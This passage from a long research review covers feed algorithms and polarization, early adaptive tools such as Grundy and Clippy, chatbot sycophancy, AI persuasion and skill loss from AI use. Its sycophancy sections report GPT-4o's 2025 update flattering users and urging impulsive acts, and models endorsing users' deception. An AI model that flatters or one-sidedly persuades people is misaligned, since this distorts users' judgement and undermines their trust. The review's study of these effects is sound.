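A feed might spread bad feeling even if it shows people posts from both political sides. If angry posts get more clicks, a system that learns from clicks will show more of them. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli and colleagues, 2025) compared tweets selected by Twitter's ranking with tweets from a chronological feed. After reading the ranked tweets, users tended to feel better about their own political side and worse about the other. Users answered questions about each tweet right after reading it, so the study could not show how long these feelings lasted.

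Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) tested this over a longer period in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, rearranging people's feeds without the company's help. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 American users of X (formerly Twitter) installed a browser extension that intercepted their feed as it loaded. An AI model checked each political post for eight features, such as hostility to the other party, support for violence or opposition to compromise. The extension counted a post as hostile if it had at least four of them.

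After three days without changes, the extension pushed hostile posts far down some participants' feeds for a week. For others, it added about eleven hostile posts a day for a week, taken from other participants' feeds and chosen to match the recipient's politics. Each group had a comparison group whose feeds stayed the same. Before and after, people rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

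People shown fewer hostile posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party than the comparison group (95 per cent interval 0.15 to 4.06), and people shown more felt 2.48 degrees colder (0.17 to 4.79). Both intervals come close to zero, but both effects are in the direction people feared and are nearly the same size. The researchers compare each to about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties. People also felt more anger and sadness while reading feeds with more hostile posts, and less with fewer, but this effect had faded by the final survey. About three-quarters of the participants had noticed no difference in their feed, so few can have been giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

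That experiment ran for only a week, and nobody knew whether the effect would last. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to Facebook and Reddit as well as X, and ran for six months from September 2024. It randomly assigned 9,386 people to the platforms' usual ranking or to one of five alternatives. One ranked posts higher if they showed qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and another did this while also ranking insults and outrage lower. A third replaced political posts with ones that an AI model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value. A fourth used posts that contradict stereotypes about the two parties, and the fifth added news from 95 reliable outlets.

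Taken together, the alternatives reduced hostility by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one shrank by 1.5 degrees, partly because they felt less warmly towards their own. All five had effects in the same direction, but only two were statistically significant individually: adding news, and raising constructive posts while lowering outrage. The researchers found no significant change in support for political violence or in empathy for the other side. People spent slightly more time on X and slightly less on Facebook and Reddit, and reported slightly worse experiences overall.

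An effect of 0.027 would put the average person with a changed feed about 49th from the bottom for hostility among a hundred people with the usual one, a difference too small to notice in a friend. Stray's team argues that the effect would be larger if a platform changed its ranking for everyone, because people who post would adapt and because the extension did not work on phones. This is plausible, but the experiment could not test it. It was also hard to keep people using the extension. Of the 17,095 who installed it, just over half met the conditions for inclusion in the study, and the last survey had 3,739 responses, though the researchers found no sign that the changed feeds had driven people away.

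Both experiments compared the usual feed with one the researchers had designed. They show that the ranking of posts can influence hostility and that the usual ranking leaves people slightly more hostile than they could be, but neither shows that the platforms' own systems had made people hostile in the first place.

### What happened when people switched X's algorithm on

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of both switching X's real feed algorithm on and switching it off. In the summer of 2023, X let users choose between a chronological feed of posts only from accounts they followed and a feed selected by its algorithm. The researchers paid 4,965 American users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks. About three-quarters had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand, and the rest the chronological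 one.

People who switched from the time-ordered feed to the algorithm moved to the right. Of these, 25 per cent thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 20 per cent of those who stayed with the time-ordered feed. Anti-Zelensky views were also more common, at 41 per cent compared with 33 per cent. On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, the two groups differed by 0.12 standard deviations (95 per cent interval 0.04 to 0.21). Feelings towards the two parties and party support did not change.

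People who switched the other way, from the algorithm to the time-ordered feed, did not change their opinions, which matches what Guess and colleagues had found on Facebook and Instagram. Gauthier's team attributes the difference to a feedback loop in which the algorithm showed people posts from conservative activists and some people then followed those accounts. After seven weeks, 11.7 per cent of the people who had switched the algorithm on followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8 per cent of those who had not. In time order, the new followers' feeds would contain about 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. Turning the algorithm off therefore leaves much of its influence in place, because it has already changed which accounts appear in the time-ordered feed.

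X's algorithm is somewhat like a video app in which early clicks determine what people see later, but it did not simply show people more of what they already agreed with. Of the political posts it showed Democrats, 9.3 per cent were conservative, compared with 5.4 per cent in the time-ordered feed. It also showed all users 58 per cent fewer posts from news organisations. The shift in opinion may therefore come more from a general lean in the system than from personalisation. Opinions shifted mainly among Republicans and independents, and hardly at all among Democrats.

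The evidence for the shift comes from the roughly 1,200 participants who had chosen the time-ordered feed before the study. People who make that choice may respond differently from those who accept the default, and the researchers could adjust only for differences they had measured, such as age and education.

### Why some experiments found effects and others did not

| Experiment | Time with the changed feed | Effect on opinions | Effect on hostility |
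|---|---|---|---|
| Nyhan and colleagues, Facebook, 2020 | 3 months | None as large as 0.12 standard deviations | None as large as 0.12 standard deviations |
| Guess and colleagues, Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | 3 months | No significant change | No significant change |
| Liu and colleagues, imitation of YouTube, 2021–2024 | About 23 minutes | Little or none | Little or none |
| Ludwig and colleagues, migration news, 2022 | One session | More extreme among moderates | None from like-minded news |
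| Gauthier and colleagues, X, 2023 | 7 weeks | 0.12 standard deviations to the right when switched on, none when switched off | None |
| Piccardi and colleagues, X, 2024 | 7 days | Not measured | About 2 degrees up or down |
| Stray and colleagues, three platforms, 2024–2025 | Up to 6 months | Not reported | Down 0.027 standard deviations |

The results conflict less than the headlines about them do. The change in hostility Stray's team measured is less than a quarter of the smallest effect Nyhan's team could confidently exclude, so Nyhan's Facebook experiment could have produced the same small change without anyone being able to detect it.

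Facebook also shows people less politics than X. Political posts made up about 7 per cent of what the median American user saw on Facebook in 2020, but about half of the posts on X in Gauthier's study. Rearranging a Facebook feed therefore gives people fewer political posts to react to. The timing of the studies matters as well, because most Americans had probably made up their minds about Trump and Biden by the autumn of 2020, whereas the criminal investigations into Trump were still news in 2023. Platforms can change their algorithms at any time, so a finding about X in 2023 may not hold today.

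Political opinions and hostility toward the other party can change independently. The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* suggests that views on current issues may shift faster than deeper political loyalties, which might take more than seven weeks to change. Speed can't be the whole explanation, because Piccardi's participants felt differently about the other party after one week. The kind of post probably matters too. Hostility changed when Piccardi's team moved posts that expressed it, while opinions on conservative causes changed when X's algorithm promoted conservative activists. In a Facebook experiment published in 2021, the economist Ro'ee Levy offered people subscriptions to news outlets from the other side, which made them slightly less hostile to the other party but did not change their political opinions.

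All these experiments changed the feeds of some individuals while the rest of the platform stayed the same, so they would miss effects that reach everyone. For example, if a ranking rewards outrage, politicians and journalists may learn to write angrier posts, which people in the comparison group also read. None of the experiments followed people for years. Philipp Lorenz-Spreen, a researcher quoted in heise online's *Elon Musk's Opinion Machine*, says that finding long-term effects would take much larger field experiments.

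On the scale set out earlier, the fear that recommender systems would change people's tastes was never properly tested. The fear that they would change people's opinions came partly true, as did the fear that they would make people hostile to the other side, though the measured effects were small.

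## Is AI the first tool that adapts to its users?

YouTube's recommendations adapted to viewers years before ChatGPT appeared, and teaching machines adapted to pupils decades earlier. Yet many people describe AI as the first technology that adapts to us instead of making us adapt to it. If they were right, the evidence on recommender systems and teaching machines would be little help in predicting how AI will affect its users.

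### From "it speaks our language" to "it is not a tool"

The mildest version of this claim concerns how people give instructions to computers. Suleyman, in *Humans and AI will understand each other better than ever*, wrote that people had always had to fit their thoughts to interfaces designed for machines, and that from 2023 computers would start to speak our language. In a speech in May 2024, Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, described the same change as an old ambition. He said people had dreamed for about 70 years of computers that understand us "instead of us having to understand computers" (Nadella, 2024).

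The historian Yuval Noah Harari goes much further. Fortune (2023) reported him calling AI "the first tool in history that can make decisions by itself". He contrasted it with nuclear weapons, since a human had to decide to bomb Hiroshima. In an interview with the IMF (2024), he added that AI can create new ideas, and he later stopped calling it a mere tool. At Davos in January 2026, he said that a knife's owner chooses whether to cut salad or kill someone, whereas AI is a knife that can choose for itself (The News International, *When AI decides*, 2026). Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* quotes him saying that AI can also "learn and change by itself".

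The education researcher Anoush Margaryan calls this way of thinking mistaken in *AI is not an agent* (2025). She argues that an agent acts with forethought and intention and can reflect on what it does, and that current machines can't do this. She also thinks that calling AI an agent draws attention away from the people who design and control it. Her reply will persuade only those who accept her definition. Someone could agree that AI has no intentions and still worry, as Harari does, that it might pick a bombing target with nobody checking.

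In *Just a metatool*, Jon Dron of Athabasca University in Canada says he thinks AI is a "metatool" that uses other tools on the user's behalf, rather than a tool or an agent. He defines a tool as something an agent uses to do something to something else. A dish sponge fits this definition, but a dishwasher does not, because the machine does the washing. By this reasoning, a chatbot's user uses only one tool, the prompt. Dron compares the AI to a sheepdog, except that a dog has its own wants. He worries that people who call AI a tool overestimate their share of the work. He also doubts that online shops' search systems are tools for the shopper, because they promote what the shop wants to sell.

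Creative Differences' *AI is not just a tool* also rejects both labels. It treats AI as an extension of the mind, as a notebook can be, which would make AI more like older memory-extending tools than Harari thinks.

These writers mostly disagree about how independent AI is, but a machine can be independent without adapting to its users. An ordinary chess computer picks its own moves but plays the same way against everybody. SAKI, a keyboard trainer from the 1950s, adapted closely to each trainee but could do nothing else. Even if Harari is right about decisions, it doesn't follow that AI was the first tool to adapt.

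Two other writers do make adaptation central. One is Steve Watson, who studies AI in education. He says that AI systems adapt to our patterns of use and that we are "co-evolving" with them, according to the University of Cambridge's *Don’t worry about Generative AI. It’s just part of our cyborg-like future*. In his account, developers change the program in response to unexpected inputs, such as attempts to get round a chatbot's rules. But carmakers have also long watched their customers and then changed their products for everyone.

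Swann, who thinks AI takes over thinking itself, writes that "the technology is adopting us" and is learning about its users faster than they learn about it. He also complains that AI pulls everyone's writing towards the average of its training data. These complaints are hard to reconcile, because a tool that adapted closely to each writer would preserve the differences between them.

### Earlier tools that kept a record of their users

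Many tools were already recording what their users did, and adapting to it, before ChatGPT.

| Year | Tool | What it recorded | What it changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1927 | Pressey's teaching machine | Right answers to each question | Which questions stayed in the drill |
| 1956 | SAKI | Speed on each key | Time allowed and brightness of the hints |
| 1979 | Grundy | Words users chose for themselves, and their reactions to books | Which novels it suggested, and how it described them |
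| 1983 | Predictive text entry | Text typed so far | The predictions on the screen |
| 1993 | Lumière, a Microsoft prototype | Clicks, pauses, finished tasks and help topics read | Which help it offered, and when |
| 1994 | GroupLens | Ratings of articles | Forecasts of what each reader would like |
| 1995 | Knowledge tracing in the Cognitive Tutor | Right and wrong steps | How much practice each pupil got |
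| 1997 | Microsoft's Office Assistant | The most recent actions only | Which help topics it suggested |
| 2009 | Google search for people not signed in | Up to 180 days of searches and clicks | The order of results |
| 2012 | An experimental touchscreen keyboard | Where and how fingers landed | Which key each touch counted as |

AI is therefore not the first tool that adapts to its users. Pressey's machine came 95 years before ChatGPT, and even if it is too crude to count, SAKI also predates ChatGPT. Grundy and the Office Assistant are worth a closer look because they were designed to do what people now expect of an AI assistant.

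### Grundy, the librarian of 1979

Elaine Rich built a program called Grundy to recommend novels the way a good librarian does, by forming an idea of the person asking. Rich (1979) argued in *User Modeling via Stereotypes* that a program should not simply question people at length, because they describe themselves unreliably and get tired of answering. Grundy asked for a few words of self-description and inferred the rest from stereotypes, which are sets of traits that tend to occur together.

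Each stereotype gave scores to traits, usually from −5 to 5, with a confidence rating from 0 to 1,000. The one for a sports fan put love of thrills at 5 with a confidence of 700, and interest in romance at −5 with a confidence of 500. When two stereotypes disagreed, Grundy averaged their scores, weighted by confidence. The feminist stereotype put piety at −5 with a confidence of 800. If another stereotype put the same woman's piety at 1 with a confidence of 400, the result would be:

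(−5 × 800 + 1 × 400) ÷ (800 + 400) = −3

In Rich's sample session, a man typed his name as John Greene, and Grundy applied its stereotype of men because of the "John". He described himself with words including "humorous", "Jewish" and "eccentric". From "Jewish" the program inferred that he was a political liberal and interested in religion, and it suggested a novel about a girl who nearly becomes a nun. He turned it down, so Grundy asked him about its possible mistakes one at a time, starting with the inferences it had rated least certain, and found that he had no interest in man's relationship to God. It corrected his profile and eventually offered Thomas Pynchon's *The Crying of Lot 49*, which he liked the sound of. At the end of a session, the program saved the profile in a file for the user's next visit.

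Rich tested Grundy on 23 people. Users said they might like 102 of the 141 books it chose for them (72 per cent), compared with 54 of 114 books picked at random (47 per cent). The gap is large, but some of it may have come from how the books were described. Grundy also used the user's profile to decide which features of a book to mention, while the features mentioned for the random books were chosen at random. Rich did not report whether anyone enjoyed the books.

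Grundy also learned about its users as a group. It initially assumed that men like fast, suspenseful books, and it lowered both scores after a run of male intellectuals used it. When a new user's behaviour contradicted a stereotype, the program slightly lowered its confidence in that stereotype. So by 1979 one program could already remember an individual and adjust to its users in general, as chatbots do today. It also made guesses about people from their religion and sex that many of them would resent.

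### What went wrong with Clippy

Microsoft's Office Assistant, the best-known adaptive assistant, hardly adapted at all. It arrived with Office 97, usually as a talking paperclip nicknamed Clippy, and grew out of a research project called Lumière. *The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 2013; first published in 1998) describes how the researchers began by having human experts do the assistant's job. People worked on spreadsheet tasks while an expert in another room watched a copy of their screen and typed advice, which the users thought came from an experimental program.

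The experts could often work out what someone was trying to do, but they found it hard and were usually unsure. Bad advice caused problems because users took it seriously and started trying the features it mentioned. The expert then assumed the guess had been right and gave more advice of the same kind. This is the same feedback loop as in the recommender systems, except that a person gave the advice instead of software.

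The researchers then built a prototype for Excel that covered about 40 kinds of problem. It monitored users for signs of trouble, such as searching through several menus, pausing after a burst of activity, or undoing the last step. It used these signs to calculate how likely each problem was and how likely the user was to welcome help. If the likelihood of welcoming help passed a threshold the user could set, a small window offered advice. If the user ignored it, the window displayed an apology and disappeared. The prototype also kept a lasting profile of the tasks each person had completed and the help topics they had read, so it could treat experts and beginners differently.

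Microsoft left most of this out of the product. The Office Assistant covered thousands of goals, but it kept no lasting profile, did not estimate the user's skill and considered only the latest few actions. It used the researchers' calculations only when someone asked for help. Horvitz writes in *Lumiere Project* that the unrequested tips came from a simpler set of rules, which the researchers had feared would distract people. The most notorious rule offered help with writing a letter when someone typed "Dear" and a name, then pressed return. A profile like the prototype's might have recorded that the user had already written many letters without help.

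Steven Sinofsky, who worked on the Assistant, agrees on Hardcore Software that the letter offer was a mistake, but he also blames the research. He writes that Office had so many commands that the method "proved inadequate at the time", and that it hurt when one of the researchers later told *The Economist* that Microsoft had not used enough of it. Microsoft never shipped the full version, so nobody can settle the argument. But if human experts watching one person's screen struggled to guess what help that person wanted, the full version would probably have annoyed people too, though perhaps less often. According to Tom's Hardware's *Clippy, Microsoft’s hapless Office assistant, was retired 25 years ago today* (2026), Microsoft stopped turning on the Assistant by default in April 2001.

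### Keyboards that learn

Witten, Cleary and Darragh (1983) proposed a device with no fixed keyboard. It displayed guesses at what the user was about to write, based on the text so far, and the user pointed to the right one. A later version, *The Reactive Keyboard* (1989), updated its model of the user's language with every new piece of text, and its designers thought it would be especially useful to people with physical disabilities. Today's language models also learn by predicting what comes next, but from vastly more text, written by people other than the user.

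Other keyboards adapt to the typist's hands. *Personalized Input* (Findlater and Wobbrock, 2012) describes two touchscreen keyboards that learned how each person's fingers landed and used this to infer the intended key. One also moved its keys to match the typist, while the other always looked like an ordinary keyboard. In a test with 12 people over three sessions, the ordinary-looking keyboard made them 12.9 per cent faster than a standard one, with no clear change in errors. The one with moving keys made them no faster, although they found it the most comfortable and natural of the three. In this small study, people benefited most from adaptation they could not see, but the invisibility of adaptation was one of Pariser's main complaints about personalised news.

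### Which narrower claims survive?

AI is, however, the first tool to adapt to its users in open conversation. Chatbots built on large language models can discuss almost anything and fit each reply to what the person has said so far. Socrates complained that a text could not do this, and that remained true of texts for more than two thousand years. Research on computer models of users began with programs that held dialogues in ordinary language, and it was already more than a decade old when Kobsa (1993) surveyed it. But those programs dealt with narrow subjects, and Grundy accepted only single words. Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA, from 1966, accepted any sentence but mostly turned people's own words back into questions.

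AI is the first tool that can write new content for one person on nearly any subject, but an earlier program did so on the single subject of smoking. Around 2000, Ehud Reiter and colleagues at the University of Aberdeen built a program that wrote each smoker a letter based on their answers to a questionnaire. In a trial with about 2,500 smokers, the personal letters did no better than a standard one at getting people to quit. This result is a reason not to assume that a personal text works better than a general one.

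AI is not the first tool to keep a record across a user's tasks, and its memory does not cover all of them. Google combined its records from search, e-mail, YouTube and other services in 2012. OpenAI gave ChatGPT a memory in 2024 and in April 2025 extended it to draw on all of a user's past conversations, but the chatbot still knows only what the user has brought to it. Chatbots do use the record in a new way. Google could use its record to reorder links or choose an advertisement, while a chatbot that has stored a remark about a bad knee can use it when the same person asks about holidays, shoes or which flat to rent.

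Earlier tools also learned from their users' approval. GroupLens learned from ratings and Facebook's feed learned from clicks, but this approval only changed the order of things that other people had written. With a chatbot, approval shapes the answer itself, including whether it tells users they are wrong. In the usual method, people compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer. Training then pushes the chatbot towards answers that this model scores highly, so the chatbot learns to agree with users if people prefer agreement.

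### A chatbot that tried to please

Researchers call the result sycophancy, the tendency of an AI model to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes a sycophantic model as one that single-mindedly pursues human approval. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic found that people sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with them over a correct one. Models trained to predict people's preferences also sometimes scored the agreeing answer higher.

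Adapting to users can go wrong on a large scale. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and three days later it began withdrawing the update. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive actions. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed the model's memory and used more recent data. Each change had looked like an improvement on its own, but OpenAI thought that together they might have made the model too sycophantic.

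OpenAI had also tested the update on a small share of users before releasing it. But the trial relied on measures such as ratings, preferences and usage, and an overly agreeable model can score well on all of them. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) admits that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback, and promises to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction and offer more personalisation. None of this shows how many people the update harmed, or how badly.

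In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than human advisers did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. The team then ran two experiments with 1,604 people, including one in which participants discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot. People whose chatbot took their side became surer they were right and less willing to repair the relationship than people whose chatbot did not. They also trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. The experiments compared agreeable chatbots with less agreeable ones, so they don't show whether participants would have judged better by thinking the conflict over alone.

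*Sycophantic AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence* (2025), by Steve Rathje and colleagues, reports three experiments on political opinions with 3,285 people. After a short conversation with a chatbot that agreed with them, people held more extreme views and felt more certain of them. Chatbots that argued back had the opposite effect. People enjoyed the agreeable chatbots more and considered them unbiased, but thought the argumentative ones were very biased. The agreeable chatbots seem to have changed opinions by giving one-sided facts and pleased people by praising them. If so, a designer could remove much of the flattery without removing the effect on opinions.

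These effects are clearer than most effects of rearranging news feeds. But the researchers told the chatbots to agree or disagree, which is a stronger treatment than most people get from an ordinary product. They also measured opinions after only brief conversations, so the results don't show whether a year of mild agreement would change someone more, or whether people would learn to discount it.

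### Does memory make a chatbot more agreeable?

A chatbot with memory can start a conversation with a record of the user's opinions, so it could tailor its agreement to them more closely. OpenAI said in its account of the GPT-4o update that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that the company had no evidence of a general effect.

In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), Shomik Jain and colleagues compared models' answers with and without background from two weeks of real conversations by 38 people. Models usually became more agreeable with the background, and a short profile of the user, like those that memory features store, had the largest effect. The team reports a 45 per cent rise for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The effect varied between models, however. Meta's Llama 4 Scout became 15 per cent more agreeable when the background was an invented conversation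 unrelated to the user, so some of the increase may come from having any long conversation to work from.

The same study also found that models took on their users' viewpoints only when they could infer those viewpoints from the conversations. This is the closest thing in a chatbot to Pariser's filter bubble. Someone who only asks for recipes reveals little for the model to echo. With 38 participants, the study can show that such effects exist, but not how common they are among the hundreds of millions of people who use chatbots.

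### Does personal data make AI more persuasive?

A company or a campaign might also use what an AI knows about someone to change their mind. Francesco Salvi and colleagues tested this in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025) by having 900 people debate a topic online with either another person or GPT-4. In half of the debates, the opponent received a few facts about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation.

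When GPT-4 had personal information about the people it debated, their odds of ending up agreeing more with its side were 81 per cent higher than if they debated a human without that information. If the odds with a human were even, the chance of greater agreement would rise from 50 to 64 per cent. Without the information, GPT-4's advantage over human debaters was too small to tell from chance. Human debaters did no better when they had the same information.

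Larger studies found that personalisation had much less effect. In a study published in 2024, Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts had GPT-4 write political messages for 8,587 people, with some of the messages tailored to the reader's age, politics and other traits. The messages were persuasive, but the tailored ones were no more persuasive overall than the general ones. For *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 AI models on 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Personalising the conversation added less than one percentage point to the change in people's opinions. Training a model specifically to persuade raised its effect by up to 51 per cent, and instructing it well raised it by up to 27 per cent, largely by having it include more factual claims. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended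 to make them less accurate.

Salvi's result may partly reflect the setting, since a short formal debate on an assigned side is unlike most conversations. His 900 participants were also split across several conditions, which makes the estimate imprecise. I expect the large British study is closer to the truth for political opinions. But none of the three studies gave the AI anything close to the months of private conversation that a chatbot with a memory can have. Someone who has confided in a chatbot for a year may be easier to persuade than a stranger whose age and party it knows.

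Two of the fears came partly true on the scale set out earlier. One was that a flattering chatbot would distort its users' judgement. The other was that personal data would make AI more persuasive, though the largest experiment found only a tiny gain.

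## Are people losing skills by relying on AI?

The first section described an imaginary class that used calculators for a year and then did fewer sums in its head. Since the 1970s, researchers have compared real classes with and without calculators, and the pupils who used them usually kept their arithmetic skills. People who expect AI to do little harm often cite this result, so it matters how those pupils learned.

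### What happened with calculators

In the mid-1970s *Mathematics Teacher* magazine found that 72 per cent of the people it surveyed, mostly teachers and mathematicians, opposed giving calculators to seventh graders, who are about 12. Scientific American's *AI Can Transform the Classroom Just Like the Calculator* quotes one professor's objection: "What do they do when the battery runs out?"

In 1986, Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart pooled 79 studies of classes that learned the same mathematics with or without calculators. On tests taken without calculators, pupils of average ability who had learned with them did better than the comparison pupils at both calculation and problem-solving. Pupils of high or low ability did neither better nor worse.

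The exception was average pupils in the American fourth grade, aged nine or ten, who did worse at written arithmetic if they had used calculators. Children of that age are usually still learning long multiplication and division, so using a calculator may have replaced the practice they were supposed to be getting. The result could also be due to chance, since Brian Smith's smaller 1997 review of later studies found no such harm.

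In 2003, Aimee Ellington pooled 54 studies of calculator use by pupils. Their skills improved when they used calculators in both lessons and tests. When they used them only in lessons, the results were mixed, but she found no sign that calculators had held their skills back.

In these studies, calculators mostly supplemented ordinary teaching. Pupils still learned to calculate by hand and had to work out what to type in. Many of the early studies were small and short, and few covered children under eight. The Nuffield Foundation's *New review of evidence of what works in maths teaching* reports that calculators can improve calculation and problem-solving, but recommends that primary pupils use them regularly, not every day. The evidence therefore supports using calculators under a teacher's guidance, which is different from having a chatbot do all of a child's homework.

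### Chatbots in mathematics lessons

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher went over a topic, and the pupils practised on problems and then took a closed-book exam with very similar ones.

The researchers varied only what pupils could use during the practice period. Some classes had their notes and textbooks, some also had an open chat window with OpenAI's GPT-4, and some had a guarded version of GPT-4 instead. Teachers had supplied the guarded version with the correct solution to each problem and the mistakes pupils commonly make, and it was instructed to give hints but not the answer, much as older tutoring software did. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, a working paper by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues,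 gives the results, shown here as marks out of 100.

| What pupils had during practice | Practice score | Exam score without help |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook | 28 | 32 |
| Notes, textbook and open chatbot | 42 | 27 |
| Notes, textbook and guarded tutor | 65 | 32 |

The open chatbot raised practice scores by 48 per cent and lowered exam scores by 17 per cent. The drop in exam scores was about five marks, which is a large percentage only because the scores were low. With a standard deviation of 28 marks, the effect is small (d is about 0.2), but it came from only four practice periods. Pupils with the open chatbot did not think they had learned less, and those with the guarded tutor wrongly thought they had done better in the exam.

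The guarded tutor more than doubled practice scores, but pupils who used it did not learn measurably more than pupils who used a textbook. It did no measurable harm either, though the margin of error allows for anything from a loss of about three marks to a gain of about two.

The most common message pupils sent to the open chatbot was "What is the answer?" The researchers conclude that pupils did worse because they had skipped the practice. GPT-4's mistakes might also have misled them, since it gave the right answer to the practice problems only 51 per cent of the time, but the open chatbot did not do significantly more harm on problems where it tended to make errors of logic. Marks from the practice period counted towards pupils' grades, which gave them a good reason to copy.

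Pupils took the exam straight after the practice, so the experiment can't show what they remembered months later. It also took place in a single school.

### Adults learning with AI

Adults show a similar pattern. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, paid Americans to solve fraction problems online. In the second of three experiments, they analysed results from 585 people who took a short test and then worked through 11 problems. About half had GPT-5 in a sidebar, already loaded with the solutions, so they could get an answer just by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the AI without warning and set three more problems. The group offered the AI, including the few who ignored it, got 71 per cent right, compared with 77 per cent for people who had worked alone. The effect size (d) was 0.20, about the same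 as in Turkey.

In the first experiment the gap was much larger, 57 per cent against 74. But the researchers had excluded people who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, and weak participants with AI could reach three by asking it. The AI group therefore probably kept more people who were bad at fractions. In a third experiment, on reading comprehension, people again did worse once the AI was gone.

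In the second experiment, 61 per cent of those offered AI said they had used it mainly to get answers, and they scored 65 per cent on the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification scored 76 per cent, about the same as people who had worked alone, and those who had ignored the AI scored 89 per cent. The groups had scored about the same on the short test at the start. But people chose how to use the AI, and more motivated people may have been less inclined to ask for answers.

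People who had asked the AI for answers also skipped 13 per cent of the final problems, compared with 7 per cent for people who had worked alone. Liu's team thinks AI teaches people to expect instant answers, so they give up sooner. Participants may also have been annoyed at losing the AI, and their pay did not depend on getting the problems right. People are unlikely to forget fractions in a quarter of an hour, so the experiments probably measured missed practice and low motivation more than lost skill.

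The loss was larger among programmers. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 mostly junior software engineers to complete two tasks with Trio, a code library none of them knew. Half could use an AI assistant, which was a chat window with GPT-4o, according to Engineer's Codex. Minutes later, all of them took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50 per cent and the others 67, according to Anthropic, the company where the research took place. The effect size (d = 0.74) is close to what is conventionally called large. Some headlines give the loss as 17 per cent, the same figure as in the Turkish exam, but here it is 17 percentage points, or about a quarter of the comparison group's score.

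The AI group did not finish significantly faster, so these engineers gave up some understanding and saved little or no time. The gap was widest on debugging, which programmers need to find mistakes in AI-written code. InfoQ (2026) reports that people who asked the AI about concepts scored 65 per cent or more, while those who had it write the code scored below 40. But Shen and Tamkin sorted the 26 people with AI into six patterns of use, so each group had only about four people. Anthropic sells AI for coding, so its commercial interest did not favour the result.

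Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun (2025) compared chatbots with web search in a series of experiments with thousands of people. Participants used one of these tools to read about a topic, then wrote advice for a friend based on what they had learned. Dolan (2026), in *Is AI making us stupid through cognitive offloading?*, reports that the chatbot users wrote shorter, less factual and less original advice, and that readers found it less helpful. This happened even when both groups had received the same facts. Search users have to open several pages and combine the information themselves, while a chatbot's summary has already combined it. People once feared that Google would weaken their memories, but in this comparison it took more effort to use than a chatbot.

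People may have written short advice because they couldn't be bothered to write more. A delayed test is better evidence of learning. Dolan also describes an experiment by André Barcaui in which college students researched a presentation with or without a chatbot. Those who had used the chatbot remembered significantly less 45 days later.

### Do experts get worse?

All these people were learning something, and The Next Web's *Never-skilling* distinguishes their problem from deskilling. Never-skilling means a novice never becomes good, while deskilling means an expert stops practising and gets worse.

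The best-known evidence of deskilling from AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to highlight suspicious spots on the screen. In the three months before the AI was introduced, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients. In the next three months, examinations were randomly assigned to use the AI or not, and the doctors found adenomas in 22.4 per cent of the 648 patients examined without it. This was a fall of 6 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5.

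In their 2026 article *Is AI making us stupid?*, the psychologists Cash, Kelly and two colleagues take this as a sign that the doctors' skill may have decayed. But the colonoscopy study had no comparison group of doctors who never had AI, and Liu's team classes it as correlational. Anything else that changed between the two periods could have lowered the figure. For example, the clinics did 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, so the doctors may have been more rushed.

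Even with the AI, the doctors found adenomas in only about 25 per cent of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved unaided a few months earlier. A working aid should have raised the rate, so a heavier workload or a different mix of patients may have lowered the rates both with and without the AI. Loss of skill could also explain this, if the doctors had stopped looking carefully and missed growths that the AI missed too. Three months is a short time for a practised skill to fade, but it is long enough for doctors to get used to waiting for the AI to mark possible growths on the screen.

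The question matters because experts are supposed to catch the machine's mistakes. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails, which she called an irony of automation. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) extends this to AI agents, which carry out many steps by themselves and ask a person to approve some of them. It argues that supervising agents erodes the skills needed to supervise them. The argument is based on other people's research, and hardly anyone has yet followed supervisors of AI agents long enough to see whether this happens.

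### Are basic abilities at risk?

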